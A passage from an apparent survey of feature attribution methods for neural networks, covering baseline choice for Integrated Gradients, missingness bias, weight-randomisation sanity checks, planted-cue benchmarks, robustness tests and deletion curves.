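In the two-pixel model, let m be −1, so white is 0 and black is −1. The picture (1, 0) becomes (0, −1). The output is still 1, but gradient times input changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Integrated Gradients scores with an all-zero baseline change in the same way, because the zeros now encode a white picture. If the user shifts the baseline along with the data, it becomes (−1, −1), which is still black. The scores then stay at (1, 0).

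Specifying the baseline as a picture rather than a number is enough to pass the test, but passing doesn't show whether black is a good picture to compare with.

### When the object itself is dark

Black is a poor baseline for images of skin cancer, because a melanoma is often darker than the skin around it. Suppose a pixel in the lesion has a brightness of 0.1, a pixel of healthy skin has a brightness of 0.8, and the average slopes for the two are equally steep. With a black baseline, the skin pixel's score is eight times as large as the lesion pixel's. With a white baseline, the lesion pixel differs from the baseline by −0.9 and the skin pixel by −0.2, so the lesion pixel's score is 4.5 times as large.

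Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, used a "uniform" baseline for a network that distinguishes melanomas from two kinds of benign growth. When they trained the network in the standard way, the Integrated Gradients map did not follow colour changes within a melanoma. When they trained it on images with small alterations designed to mislead it, the map mostly highlighted areas of strong colour variation, a common sign of melanoma. Some maps also highlighted hairs and dark artefacts. The researchers judged the maps by eye, so the improvement is in how plausible the maps look.

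### Average colours, blur and noise

Replacing black with the average colour moves the problem, because pixels of average colour now score 0. In a table of patients, the average blood sugar is a more sensible reference than 0, but blood sugar then scores 0 for a patient with an average level, even if the model used the normal reading to rule out a disease. An average can also be an impossible value. If 30% of patients smoke, the average is 0.3 for a feature that can only be 0 or 1.

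Zero differences can be avoided by using as the baseline the picture farthest from the input, with every pixel either black or white. For the two-pixel input (1, 0), this is (0, 1), which has an output of −1, and both pixels score 1. The scores add up to 2 because they measure the contrast with an opposite picture. Sturmfels and colleagues reject this baseline as a model of absence because it contains a lot of information about the original image.

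A blurred copy of the photograph is an intuitive baseline because it removes detail. But blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. If a whale's black pixels have value 0, their blurred values might be 0.02 deep inside the body and 0.5 at the edge against bright water. If the gradients are equal, the edge then scores 25 times as much as the interior. A blurred baseline therefore gives higher scores to outlines and fine texture, regardless of what the network uses.

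Random noise treats all parts of the picture alike, but it matches some pixels by accident. If each baseline value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, about one pixel value in ten will get a low score just because it is within 0.05 of its baseline value. Averaging the scores over many noise images removes these accidental low scores, but Goh and colleagues point out that a noise image is just as foreign to the network as a black one.

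Adding noise to the input itself has a different drawback, because the resulting baseline keeps most of the photograph's content. For a linear model, the average output over these noisy copies equals the output for the original, and the average score of every feature is 0, however large its weight. Goh and colleagues' SmoothTaylor method averages over noisy copies in this way to avoid choosing a fixed baseline, so with enough copies it also gives both pixels of the two-pixel model a score of 0.

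### Expected gradients

Instead of inventing a reference image, one can use the training data. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines from a distribution D, normally the training set:

φ_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

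To estimate this, one repeats three steps and averages the results.

1. Pick a random training example x′ as the baseline.
2. Pick a random point on the straight line from x′ to the input and compute the slopes there.
3. Multiply each slope by the difference between the input and x′.

Each repetition takes one backward pass. The scores are complete, but Sturmfels and colleagues found that the sum of the scores approached the correct total more slowly than with a single baseline, because both the example and the point vary.

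Averaging scores over baselines drawn from the data can give a normal blood sugar reading a nonzero score. Suppose the predicted risk is (x − 1)², where 1 is the normal level, and half of the patients in the data have a level of 0.5 and half a level of 1.5. The mean baseline is 1, so a patient with a level of 1 scores 0. Expected gradients instead compares this patient with each group and averages the results. The risk is 0.25 for both groups and 0 for the patient, so the score is −0.25, which is correct because the normal reading lowers the predicted risk.

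The improvement depends on the model being nonlinear. For a linear model with weights w_i, the slope is constant and can be taken out of the average:

φ_i = w_i · (x_i − E[x′_i])

This is the score from Integrated Gradients with the mean as the baseline, so a feature with an average value again scores 0. For the two-pixel model, averaging over black and white baselines gives (0.5, 0.5), the same scores as a mid-grey baseline.

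Erion and colleagues compared the methods on 18 measures of how well a ranking picks out the important features, using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of them, but the margins were small. On one measure, expected gradients scored 3.73, Integrated Gradients 3.67, and the raw gradient 0.10. They report p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, but this assumes that the 18 measures are independent, and all of them use the same data and many are similar. The result supports only a slight advantage. Expected gradients was mainly meant for use during training, where a single draw per example is enough.

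Using training photographs as baselines also creates paths through images unlike any the network was trained on. For example, the midpoint between a goldfinch and a truck looks like a double exposure. The scores also depend on what the dataset contains, so a hospital with many severe cases will get different attributions than a hospital with few, even for the same patient and the same model.

### A healthy version of the same scan

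Some diseases show up in data as the absence of a normal signal. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of manometry, a recording of pressure in the oesophagus, where low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. A zero baseline is close to these low values, so it suppresses the scores in the region that shows the disease.

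Their alternative is a counterfactual baseline, an artificial healthy version of the patient's own scan. It has to look like a real scan, differ little from the original, and give a classifier output near zero for the disease. They generated such images in two ways. The first used a network that compressed the scan into a short code. They adjusted the code until the classifier's output moved towards "healthy", then turned it back into an image. The second used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. It added noise to the scan and removed it while steering towards healthy scans, without using the classifier.

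Geiger and colleagues then measured what share of the attribution fell outside the region that annotators had marked as diseased. Lower is better.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blur | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Expected gradients | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Healthy version (compressed code) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
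| Healthy version (diffusion) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The healthy versions did best overall. Blur came close on chest X-rays, but most of the attribution on those images fell outside the diseased area with every baseline. Zeros did better than the other standard choices on brain scans, probably because the background of these scans is black and so receives no attribution.

The factor that hides black pixels helps when the baseline is a healthy version of the scan. Every pixel that the healthy version leaves unchanged scores zero, so a perfect healthy version confines the attribution to the disease. The good maps might therefore come from the generator alone, without any contribution from the classifier. Geiger and colleagues tested this by using the plain difference between the scan and its healthy version as a map. Between 87% and 97% of that map fell outside the marked regions, so the classifier's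 slopes account for much of the good maps' accuracy.

Agreement with annotators still measures plausibility. If a classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan and the healthy version keeps that label, the label scores zero and the map shows only diseased tissue. The condition on the output gives some protection, because the output for the disease would probably stay high with the label still in place, but a user would have to check this for each scan. The method also requires training a generative model first, and Geiger and colleagues name the extra computation as the main limitation.

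*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines absence by the network's prediction rather than by the picture. The method changes the input step by step until the network gives all classes nearly equal probability, and adds up the slopes along the way. It still has a baseline picture, but many pictures can produce equal probabilities, and the route determines which one is used. If the output of the two-pixel model is the difference between two logits, every uniform grey gives equal probabilities, and the steepest route from (1, 0) happens to end at mid-grey.

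### Missingness bias

With occlusion, the filler can itself look like evidence for a class. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, the network classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the patches. A pattern of black squares resembles a crossword. The researchers use the term "missingness bias" for such errors, in which the model reacts to the filler instead of to the absence of what was there.

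They measured it on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, by removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. ViT-S is a transformer that treats each patch as a separate token with a known position, so they could delete the tokens and leave no filler.

With half the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first. With a quarter of the image black, the new predictions mostly had little to do with the original ones. The transformer's predictions stayed the same for much longer, and when they did change, it was usually to a related class.

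The bias carries over to attributions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight filler colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, agreement was barely better than between random rankings. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because deleting a token involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

The comparison changes both the type of network and the way of removing patches, but a second experiment helps to separate their effects. When Jain and colleagues retrained the networks with half of the patches missing at random, ResNet-50 became much more stable under blacking out, while the transformer hardly changed. This suggests that much of the bias comes from a lack of training on images with black patches. Retraining ResNet-50 takes about 20 hours on four graphics processors, and the attribution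 then describes the retrained network, not the original.

### Correcting the outputs instead of the network

A cheaper remedy leaves the network as it is. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, pass its logits z through a linear correction:

R(z) = Wz + b

They fit W and b so that the corrected output for a masked input predicts the class the network chose for the intact input. With four classes, W and b contain only 20 numbers in total. The objective is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, they recommend a separate correction for each level.

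To measure the bias, let p_c be the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c the share of masked inputs. The missingness bias is

Σ_c q_c · log(q_c / p_c)

which is 0 if masking leaves the shares unchanged. For two classes, a shift from 50:50 to 74:26 gives about 0.12. The table shows Sridhar and colleagues' results for images and text, with black patches and a meaningless filler word as the uncorrected case.

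| Dataset | No correction | Average colour, or deleted words | Masking built into the network | Retraining | Linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.022 | 0.0043 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| Medical questions (MedMCQA) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |

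The correction had the lowest bias in four of these five cases and on three other tabular datasets. The comparison was somewhat uneven because it used a separate correction for each masking level but only one retrained model. When a single correction was used for all levels, retraining usually did better.

Built-in masking hardly helped on the medical images, although the similar approach of Jain and colleagues worked well on ImageNet. The bias measure may be part of the reason. If masking covers a tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable prediction for what remains, but the formula counts the shift towards "healthy" as bias. The formula can also miss errors. If masking changes as many predictions from cat to dog as from dog to cat, the share of each class stays the same and the bias is 0.

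Better class shares don't necessarily mean better attributions. On the brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues found that the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved the prediction better on their own after the correction. But these scores explain the network together with its correction. The method also needs the logits, which are unavailable for many commercial models, and its number of parameters grows with the square of the number of classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require about a million parameters, with a serious risk of overfitting.

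### Zero vectors, padding and trained masks in text

For a language model, the zero baseline replaces a word's vector with zeros. No word in the vocabulary has this vector, so nothing in training teaches the model to treat it as neutral. Padding tokens seem more natural because they already serve as filler to bring texts to the same length, but models normally ignore them and so do not learn what one should mean in the middle of a sentence. Deleting the word needs no filler, but it shifts the words that follow and can leave the sentence ungrammatical. In the table above, deletion was slightly better than a filler word on one set of questions and clearly worse on the other.

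A model can instead learn a representation of a missing token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. For each training text, the procedure picks a masking rate t between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a mask token with probability t, and trains the model to restore the originals. The model therefore trains on texts with only a few masked tokens as well as texts that are almost entirely masked. The paper describes the mask as a trained representation of "no information at this position" and uses it as the baseline for attributions.

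This answers the objection that the model has never seen the filler, during the original training and without a second model or a correction. However, Integrated Gradients also needs points between the baseline and the input, and a vector halfway between the mask and a word is as unfamiliar to the model as a zero vector. Removal methods avoid this problem because they only use whole masks.

The other difficulty is redundancy. A model trained to fill gaps predicts a missing word from its neighbours, so masking "wonderful" in "a wonderful film, I loved every minute" may barely change the model's output. Models trained only to predict the next word usually have no mask token, so their users still have to choose among the other fillers.

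### Whether the baseline is a defect at all

Defenders of baselines reply that every explanation compares the actual case with another one. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, give the example of a car's speed, which must be measured relative to something, normally the road. On this view, the three answers for the two-pixel model do not conflict. The output is higher than for a black picture because a is white, and higher than for a white picture because b is black. Sturmfels and colleagues concede that the zero scores are part of what a baseline means, since a feature that counts as missing should not get credit.

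The reply is right that no baseline could be correct for every purpose. If a doctor asks why a scan looks diseased rather than healthy, a healthy version of the scan is a good baseline. But few people have a question that calls for a comparison with zero. Nobody wants to know why a patient is at higher risk than someone with no blood sugar, for example. The constant-shift test also shows that the comparison zero provides can change when a programmer stores the pixels differently.

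The analogy with speed also fails. Measuring from a moving train instead of the road changes the velocities of all cars by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same and one set of measurements can be converted into the other. In the two-pixel model, changing the baseline from black to white reverses which pixel matters. For a nonlinear network, the scores from one baseline do not determine the scores from another, so one has to run the method again.

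Cui and Fan favour an all-zero input because, they argue, people and models both read an image from pixel values that start at 0. That is doubtful for people, who see a mole against skin, not against black. Cui and Fan also note that an object detector given a black image still reports objects, with positions and class scores. If it gives an object a score of 0.3 on a black image and 0.9 on a photograph, the attribution accounts for only the difference of 0.6. Reporting the baseline output along with the map would at least let readers see how much of the score the map leaves out.

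## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Different baselines and different questions account for some of this disagreement, but some of it may be error. Researchers can't tell on an ordinary network because they don't know what information it uses, so they build cases where they do know. They plant a cue that the network has to use, or scramble its weights so that it can't use anything it learned, and then check whether the saliency map reflects this.

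### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of an image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and ending at the first layer. After each step they recomputed the saliency map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. By the last step none of the trained weights remain, so a map that still looks the same cannot depend on what the network had learned.

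Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed at any step. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed for the same reason. The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape was unrelated to its label.

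For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. When they compared absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

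The multiplication by the input explains this. Suppose three pixels have values 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and scrambling the weights changes their slopes from (2, −1, 1) to (−1, 2, −2). Gradient times input then changes from (0, −0.1, 0.9) to (0, 0.2, −1.8), which reverses the order of the signed scores but preserves the order of their absolute values. With a zero baseline, the black background of the digit images always scores zero, so the digit stands out even in the map of an untrained network.

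Outlines in a gradient map can also come from the network's architecture, without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one small filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. Inside a uniform area, the same ones are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge a different set is active and the gradient changes.

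### Objections to the randomisation test

A saliency map can also look the same for a trained and a random network because the right answer is the same for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit image contains nothing but the digit, so the map for a trained network should highlight it, and a random network may well respond to it too. They designed tasks where the right answers for the two networks differ. In one, each picture showed two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for a network trained on the task.

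Yona and Greenfeld conclude that this test gives no reason to prefer the raw gradient to guided backpropagation. They judged only a few maps by eye, and the trained network was right only about 77% of the time. Their result shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but on ordinary photographs its map still looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

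(2·cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, the factor is 0.005, which counts as an excellent result because the maps are so different. A method that returned random numbers would therefore beat every real one. Raw gradients of deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, and this probably accounts for part of their good showing.

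A faithful map should also stay partly the same after the scrambling. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the lake should score zero before and after. Strong activations tend to keep their influence too. If two neurons have activations of 5 and 1, and we draw a weight for each from the same normal distribution around zero, the stronger neuron makes the larger contribution, in absolute terms, about seven times out of eight.

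Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past its weights unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. This was correct, since the network itself had barely changed. They recommend using randomisation only to test whether the weights affect a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

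A third complication is that a method's result depends on the details of the test. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly, in which Integrated Gradients passes if the signs of its attributions are kept, and a 2021 study with images and text, in which the same methods performed very differently depending on the model and task.

Researchers still use the test on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a vision transformer designed to explain its classifications patch by patch. Randomising the layers changed HiT's maps considerably, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result rules out a map that ignores the weights, but it doesn't establish this conclusion, because a map of pure noise would have changed just as much.

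### Planting a cue that the network must use

While scrambling shows what a network cannot be using, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) tests whether a map finds what a network does use. Yang and Kim pasted cut-out objects such as dogs and backpacks onto photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The resulting dataset, BAM, has 100,000 images and combines each of ten objects with each of ten scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

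Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The object should therefore get a much higher score in the object network than in the scene network. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. Guided backpropagation drew the edges of the dog almost regardless of how much the dog mattered.

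Yang and Kim also checked whether the scene network alone gave a pasted object a lower score than the scenery it covered, as it should. Grad-CAM and the raw gradient did best on this test, although the raw gradient had shown little contrast between the two networks. A method's rank thus depended on the comparison.

BAM shows only that an object matters more in one case than in another. In one variant, dogs appeared in every training picture of a bamboo forest and in no other scene. Without the dog, accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78%. So the network used the dog but still recognised most of the forests without it, and nobody knows what the dog's exact share of the score should be.

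*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) closed this gap by making everything except the cue useless. The procedure for two similar bird species was as follows.

1. Give every photograph a new label at random, so that the bird no longer predicts the label.
2. Alter the photographs with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, shifting the colours or blurring a region.
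3. Train a network on the result. Without the alteration it would be right half the time on average, so a network with high accuracy must be using it.

They then measured what share of the total absolute score fell inside the region that the alteration affects:

share = Σ |φ_i| over the region / Σ |φ_i| over the whole picture

Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate, and for these the share should have been close to 100%. The best method, SHAP, reached 69% on average. Random scores would have reached 40%, because the regions covered 40% of the picture on average. SHAP did better the more visible a watermark was, but people most need help with the cues they would otherwise overlook.

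The maps did worse when the network relied on the absence of a feature. A network can recognise the unmarked class by the absence of a watermark, in which case the map should highlight the empty spot where the watermark would be. Removal methods can hide a watermark but not add one, so they cannot measure how adding one would change the prediction.

The target of 100% is probably too strict. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels. If 1,000 watermark pixels each score 1 and the rest each score 0.02 in absolute value, the watermark's share of the total is only about 50%. Those small scores can be correct, because high accuracy requires only that the right class has the highest logit, and that logit may still vary a little with the rest of the picture. This does not account for the large differences that Zhou and colleagues found between kinds of alteration.

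They ran a similar test on attention weights. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network predicted the label correctly more than 97% of the time, which was possible only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on language models by planting hidden instructions in prompts, and a removal method nearly always identified those instructions as the cause of the output.

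### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the situation of an engineer who receives a network and doesn't know that it relies on, for example, a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a tag, stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one class, so they knew where to look.

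To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures from other classes. They counted the network as dependent on the cue if its prediction switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. Networks whose predictions switched less than 10% of the time for every cue served as normal ones. The researchers then compared maps from four gradient methods.

The maps of dependent networks highlighted the tag or the stripes when a picture contained them, but were less reliable for the blur. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only pictures without it, and on those the maps of dependent and normal networks looked too similar to raise suspicion. Some maps of normal networks also highlighted a tag that the network ignored. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions can confirm an existing suspicion about a visible cue, provided that someone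 tests pictures containing the cue.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute how this study compared maps. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which highlight the shortcut exactly when a network uses it, and heatmaps of noise. On the measure for unknown shortcuts, where a low similarity is good, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996, so the measure did not distinguish perfect explanations from worthless ones. The measure was again SSIM, whose formula allows such high values for unrelated maps if their variances are small compared with C.

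They replaced the measure with a classifier that takes a heatmap and predicts whether the network it was computed from relies on a shortcut. For each cue, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it, on pictures of simple shapes, and kept 30 of each for testing. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Planted cue | All pictures | Pictures of the cue's class without the cue | Pictures of other classes without the cue |
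|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Stripe | 83% | 90% | 69% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 72% | 86% | 61% |

Heatmaps thus contain traces of a shortcut even when the picture does not show it, often in a form that people can't see. However, the classifier had learned from 140 networks, half of which used the cue it was meant to detect. An engineer with a single suspicious network has no such training set, so the practical conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues mostly still holds.

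### How far planted cues resemble natural ones

Yang and Kim argue that planted cues make an easy test, so a method that fails it will probably fail on natural images too, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work on them. That seems right, because most of the planted cues are in one part of the picture and predict the label perfectly. Natural shortcuts are often spread out and usually come with other evidence for the same label. For instance, the tagged horse photographs in PASCAL VOC also showed horses.

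Zhou and colleagues varied this. If each photograph keeps its original label with probability 0.8, a network that ignores the watermark can be right at most 80% of the time. They calculate that the watermark's Shapley share must then be at least 0.7 for a perfect network. If every photograph keeps its label, the bird alone is enough for perfect accuracy, and the network might not use the watermark at all. Experimenters know less about the right answer as the planted cue becomes more natural.

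Planted cues are more useful for testing an attribution method before using it to explain a real network. Zhou and colleagues recommend training other networks that must use a particular cue and doing a "dry run" of the method on them. If the method misses a hospital tag that one of these networks certainly relies on, then a map of the real network that doesn't highlight the tag is poor evidence that the tag plays no role. If the method finds the tag, that gives some reassurance about that kind of cue, but little about cues that were not planted.

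### Networks that imitate known equations

A physical system can provide a reference without any planting. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection that meteorologists use to study chaos. Three numbers describe its state:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The equations determine how strongly each number affects the others. For example, raising y by a small amount makes x grow faster by ten times that amount. Higgs and colleagues followed such effects through 25 small time steps to calculate the true slope of each future value with respect to each present one. They trained a network to make the same forecast, 0.25 time units ahead, and its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

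They built three references from the equations alone. The first, for the raw gradient, contains the true slopes. The second, for gradient times input and LRP, multiplies the slopes by the state. The third, for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, averages the slopes along a path from a baseline. The table shows how well the methods agreed with the reference for their own family and with those for other families. It omits one LRP rule from the magnitudes because that rule discards negative contributions.

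| | Own reference | Another family's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores with the right sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation of magnitudes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The signed scores of the raw gradient were almost uncorrelated with those of gradient times input and LRP (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02). Each family of methods was close to correct on the quantity it is meant to measure but a poor guide to what the other families measure, which supports treating sensitivity and shares separately. Most methods would have failed a test that used one "true" attribution for all of them, because they measure something else.

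The zero baseline is awkward here too. In the original coordinates, the state (0, 0, 0) is an unstable equilibrium that the system never visits in its normal course. After the usual rescaling of the data, zero represents the average state, but the system need not pass through that state either.

Agreement with the references was worst where the network's forecasts were most accurate. In calm regions small errors do not grow, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still predict well. Where the system is unstable, the forecasts were less accurate but the slopes were closer to the true ones. The raw gradient is exactly the network's slope, so any difference from the true slope comes from what the network failed to learn, not from the method. Unlike planted cues, which give information about the network itself, the references describe the physical system.

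The same distinction matters for full-sized weather models. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Tian and colleagues compared the slopes of GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather, with those of a conventional physical model. GraphCast's slopes were numerically exact, yet they overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold. A map of those slopes would accurately describe GraphCast but mislead readers about the atmosphere.

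### Changing the map but not the prediction

Another type of experiment keeps the prediction nearly fixed and tests whether the map changes. Yang and Kim added a patch that looked like a dog to a picture of a scene, then adjusted the patch until the network's outputs were almost the same as without it. In one example, the logit vector moved by a distance of 0.2, compared with its length of 31.9. Apart from Grad-CAM and the raw gradient, most methods scored the patched region much higher than before in over 80% of the pictures.

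Yang and Kim call these false positives, but that label is too simple for methods that compute shares. A patch can contain evidence for a class and evidence against it that cancel out. If its parts score 3 and −3, the sum of 0 correctly reflects the unchanged output, but Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so their map would show the 3. Multiplying by the input also makes a bright patch visible whatever the network does with it. Both effects are reasons not to read such a map as a list of what changed the output.

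Other experiments attack the map with tiny changes to the input. The usual attack, described by Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Robustness*, searches close to a picture for another that the network puts in the same class but that has a very different map. The function max(x₁, x₂), which also made Integrated Gradients unstable, shows how this can happen. When x₂ overtakes x₁, the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while the output barely changes. Both gradients are correct, and they differ because the attack has crossed a kink in the function.

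Someone who controls the weights can change the saliency map without changing the predictions on real data. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and replace the model x₁ with 11x₁ − 10x₂. Every prediction on real data stays the same, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (11, −10), and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changes in the same proportion. According to Sarpong and Commey, manipulations can produce arbitrary maps with negligible changes to the prediction. Because the map also reflects how the network behaves on inputs that never occur, an auditor who receives a network from a party with something to hide can't rely on the map, even if the method computes it correctly.

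Kiourti and colleagues argue that the usual robustness tests do not separate the fragility of a method from the fragility of the network it explains. They trained an accurate and an inaccurate network on each of three image datasets and ranked attribution methods by how much their maps changed between similar pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Integrated Gradients came last for the accurate network (83.9% correct) but fourth for the inaccurate one (56.9%). On chest X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third place to last. The rankings should not have depended so much on the quality of the network if the test measured only the method.

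Their alternative counts two pictures as similar only if they look alike and the network gives the predicted class a similar logit. For each picture, they train a generator to produce such variants, then average the distance between the saliency maps. With this measure, the methods ranked in the same order for accurate and inaccurate networks.

The criticism of the older tests is convincing, and the max function shows why it must hold for gradients. But the replacement has problems too. The examples in the paper allow the logit to differ by up to 5, which multiplies the odds of one class against another by about 150 if the other logits don't change. Two pictures can also get the same logit for different reasons, and then their maps should differ. The distance, as defined, grows with the scale of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten makes a method look ten times less robust. Stability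 also has little value by itself, since a map that never changed would be perfectly robust. In Kiourti and colleagues' comparison, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, which they measured by removing features and checking how well the scores predicted the change in output.

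## Tests that delete inputs or retrain the model

An ordinary photograph has no planted cue to check a map against, and different methods rank its pixels quite differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a median correlation between methods below 0.5, which is low, since two rankings of three words that differ only in the order of the top two have a correlation of 0.5. To choose between such rankings, researchers delete the features a method ranks highest and measure how far the network's output falls.

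### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose a network outputs 0.9 for "dog" on a picture made of four patches. Patches A, B, C and D add 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to this output, and the network outputs 0 for a picture made only of filler. The deletion curve has four steps, one for each patch.

1. Rank the patches by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked patch with the filler and record the output.
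3. Replace the next patch as well, and continue until only filler remains.
4. Average the recorded outputs. This average is the area under the curve, and lower is better, because deleting the patches that matter makes the output collapse early.

The insertion curve starts from the filler and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a higher average is better.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
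|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.775 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.55 | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.35 |

Many papers report the insertion score minus the deletion score, here 0.65 and −0.2. Both curves depend only on the order of the patches, so they cannot be used to check whether a patch's score is the right size.

There may also be no single ranking that is best at every step. For a·b + 0.6·c, with all three inputs at 1 and a zero filler, the best single input to keep is c, but the best pair is a and b, which leaves out c. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, prove that if the best set of each size contains the next smaller best set, the ranking with the largest insertion area gives the best set at every size. They concede that this condition is unrealistic for many models.

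### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

With text, researchers often evaluate a short selection of words S instead of a full ranking. They compare the model's output for the whole text x with two altered versions:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(S alone)

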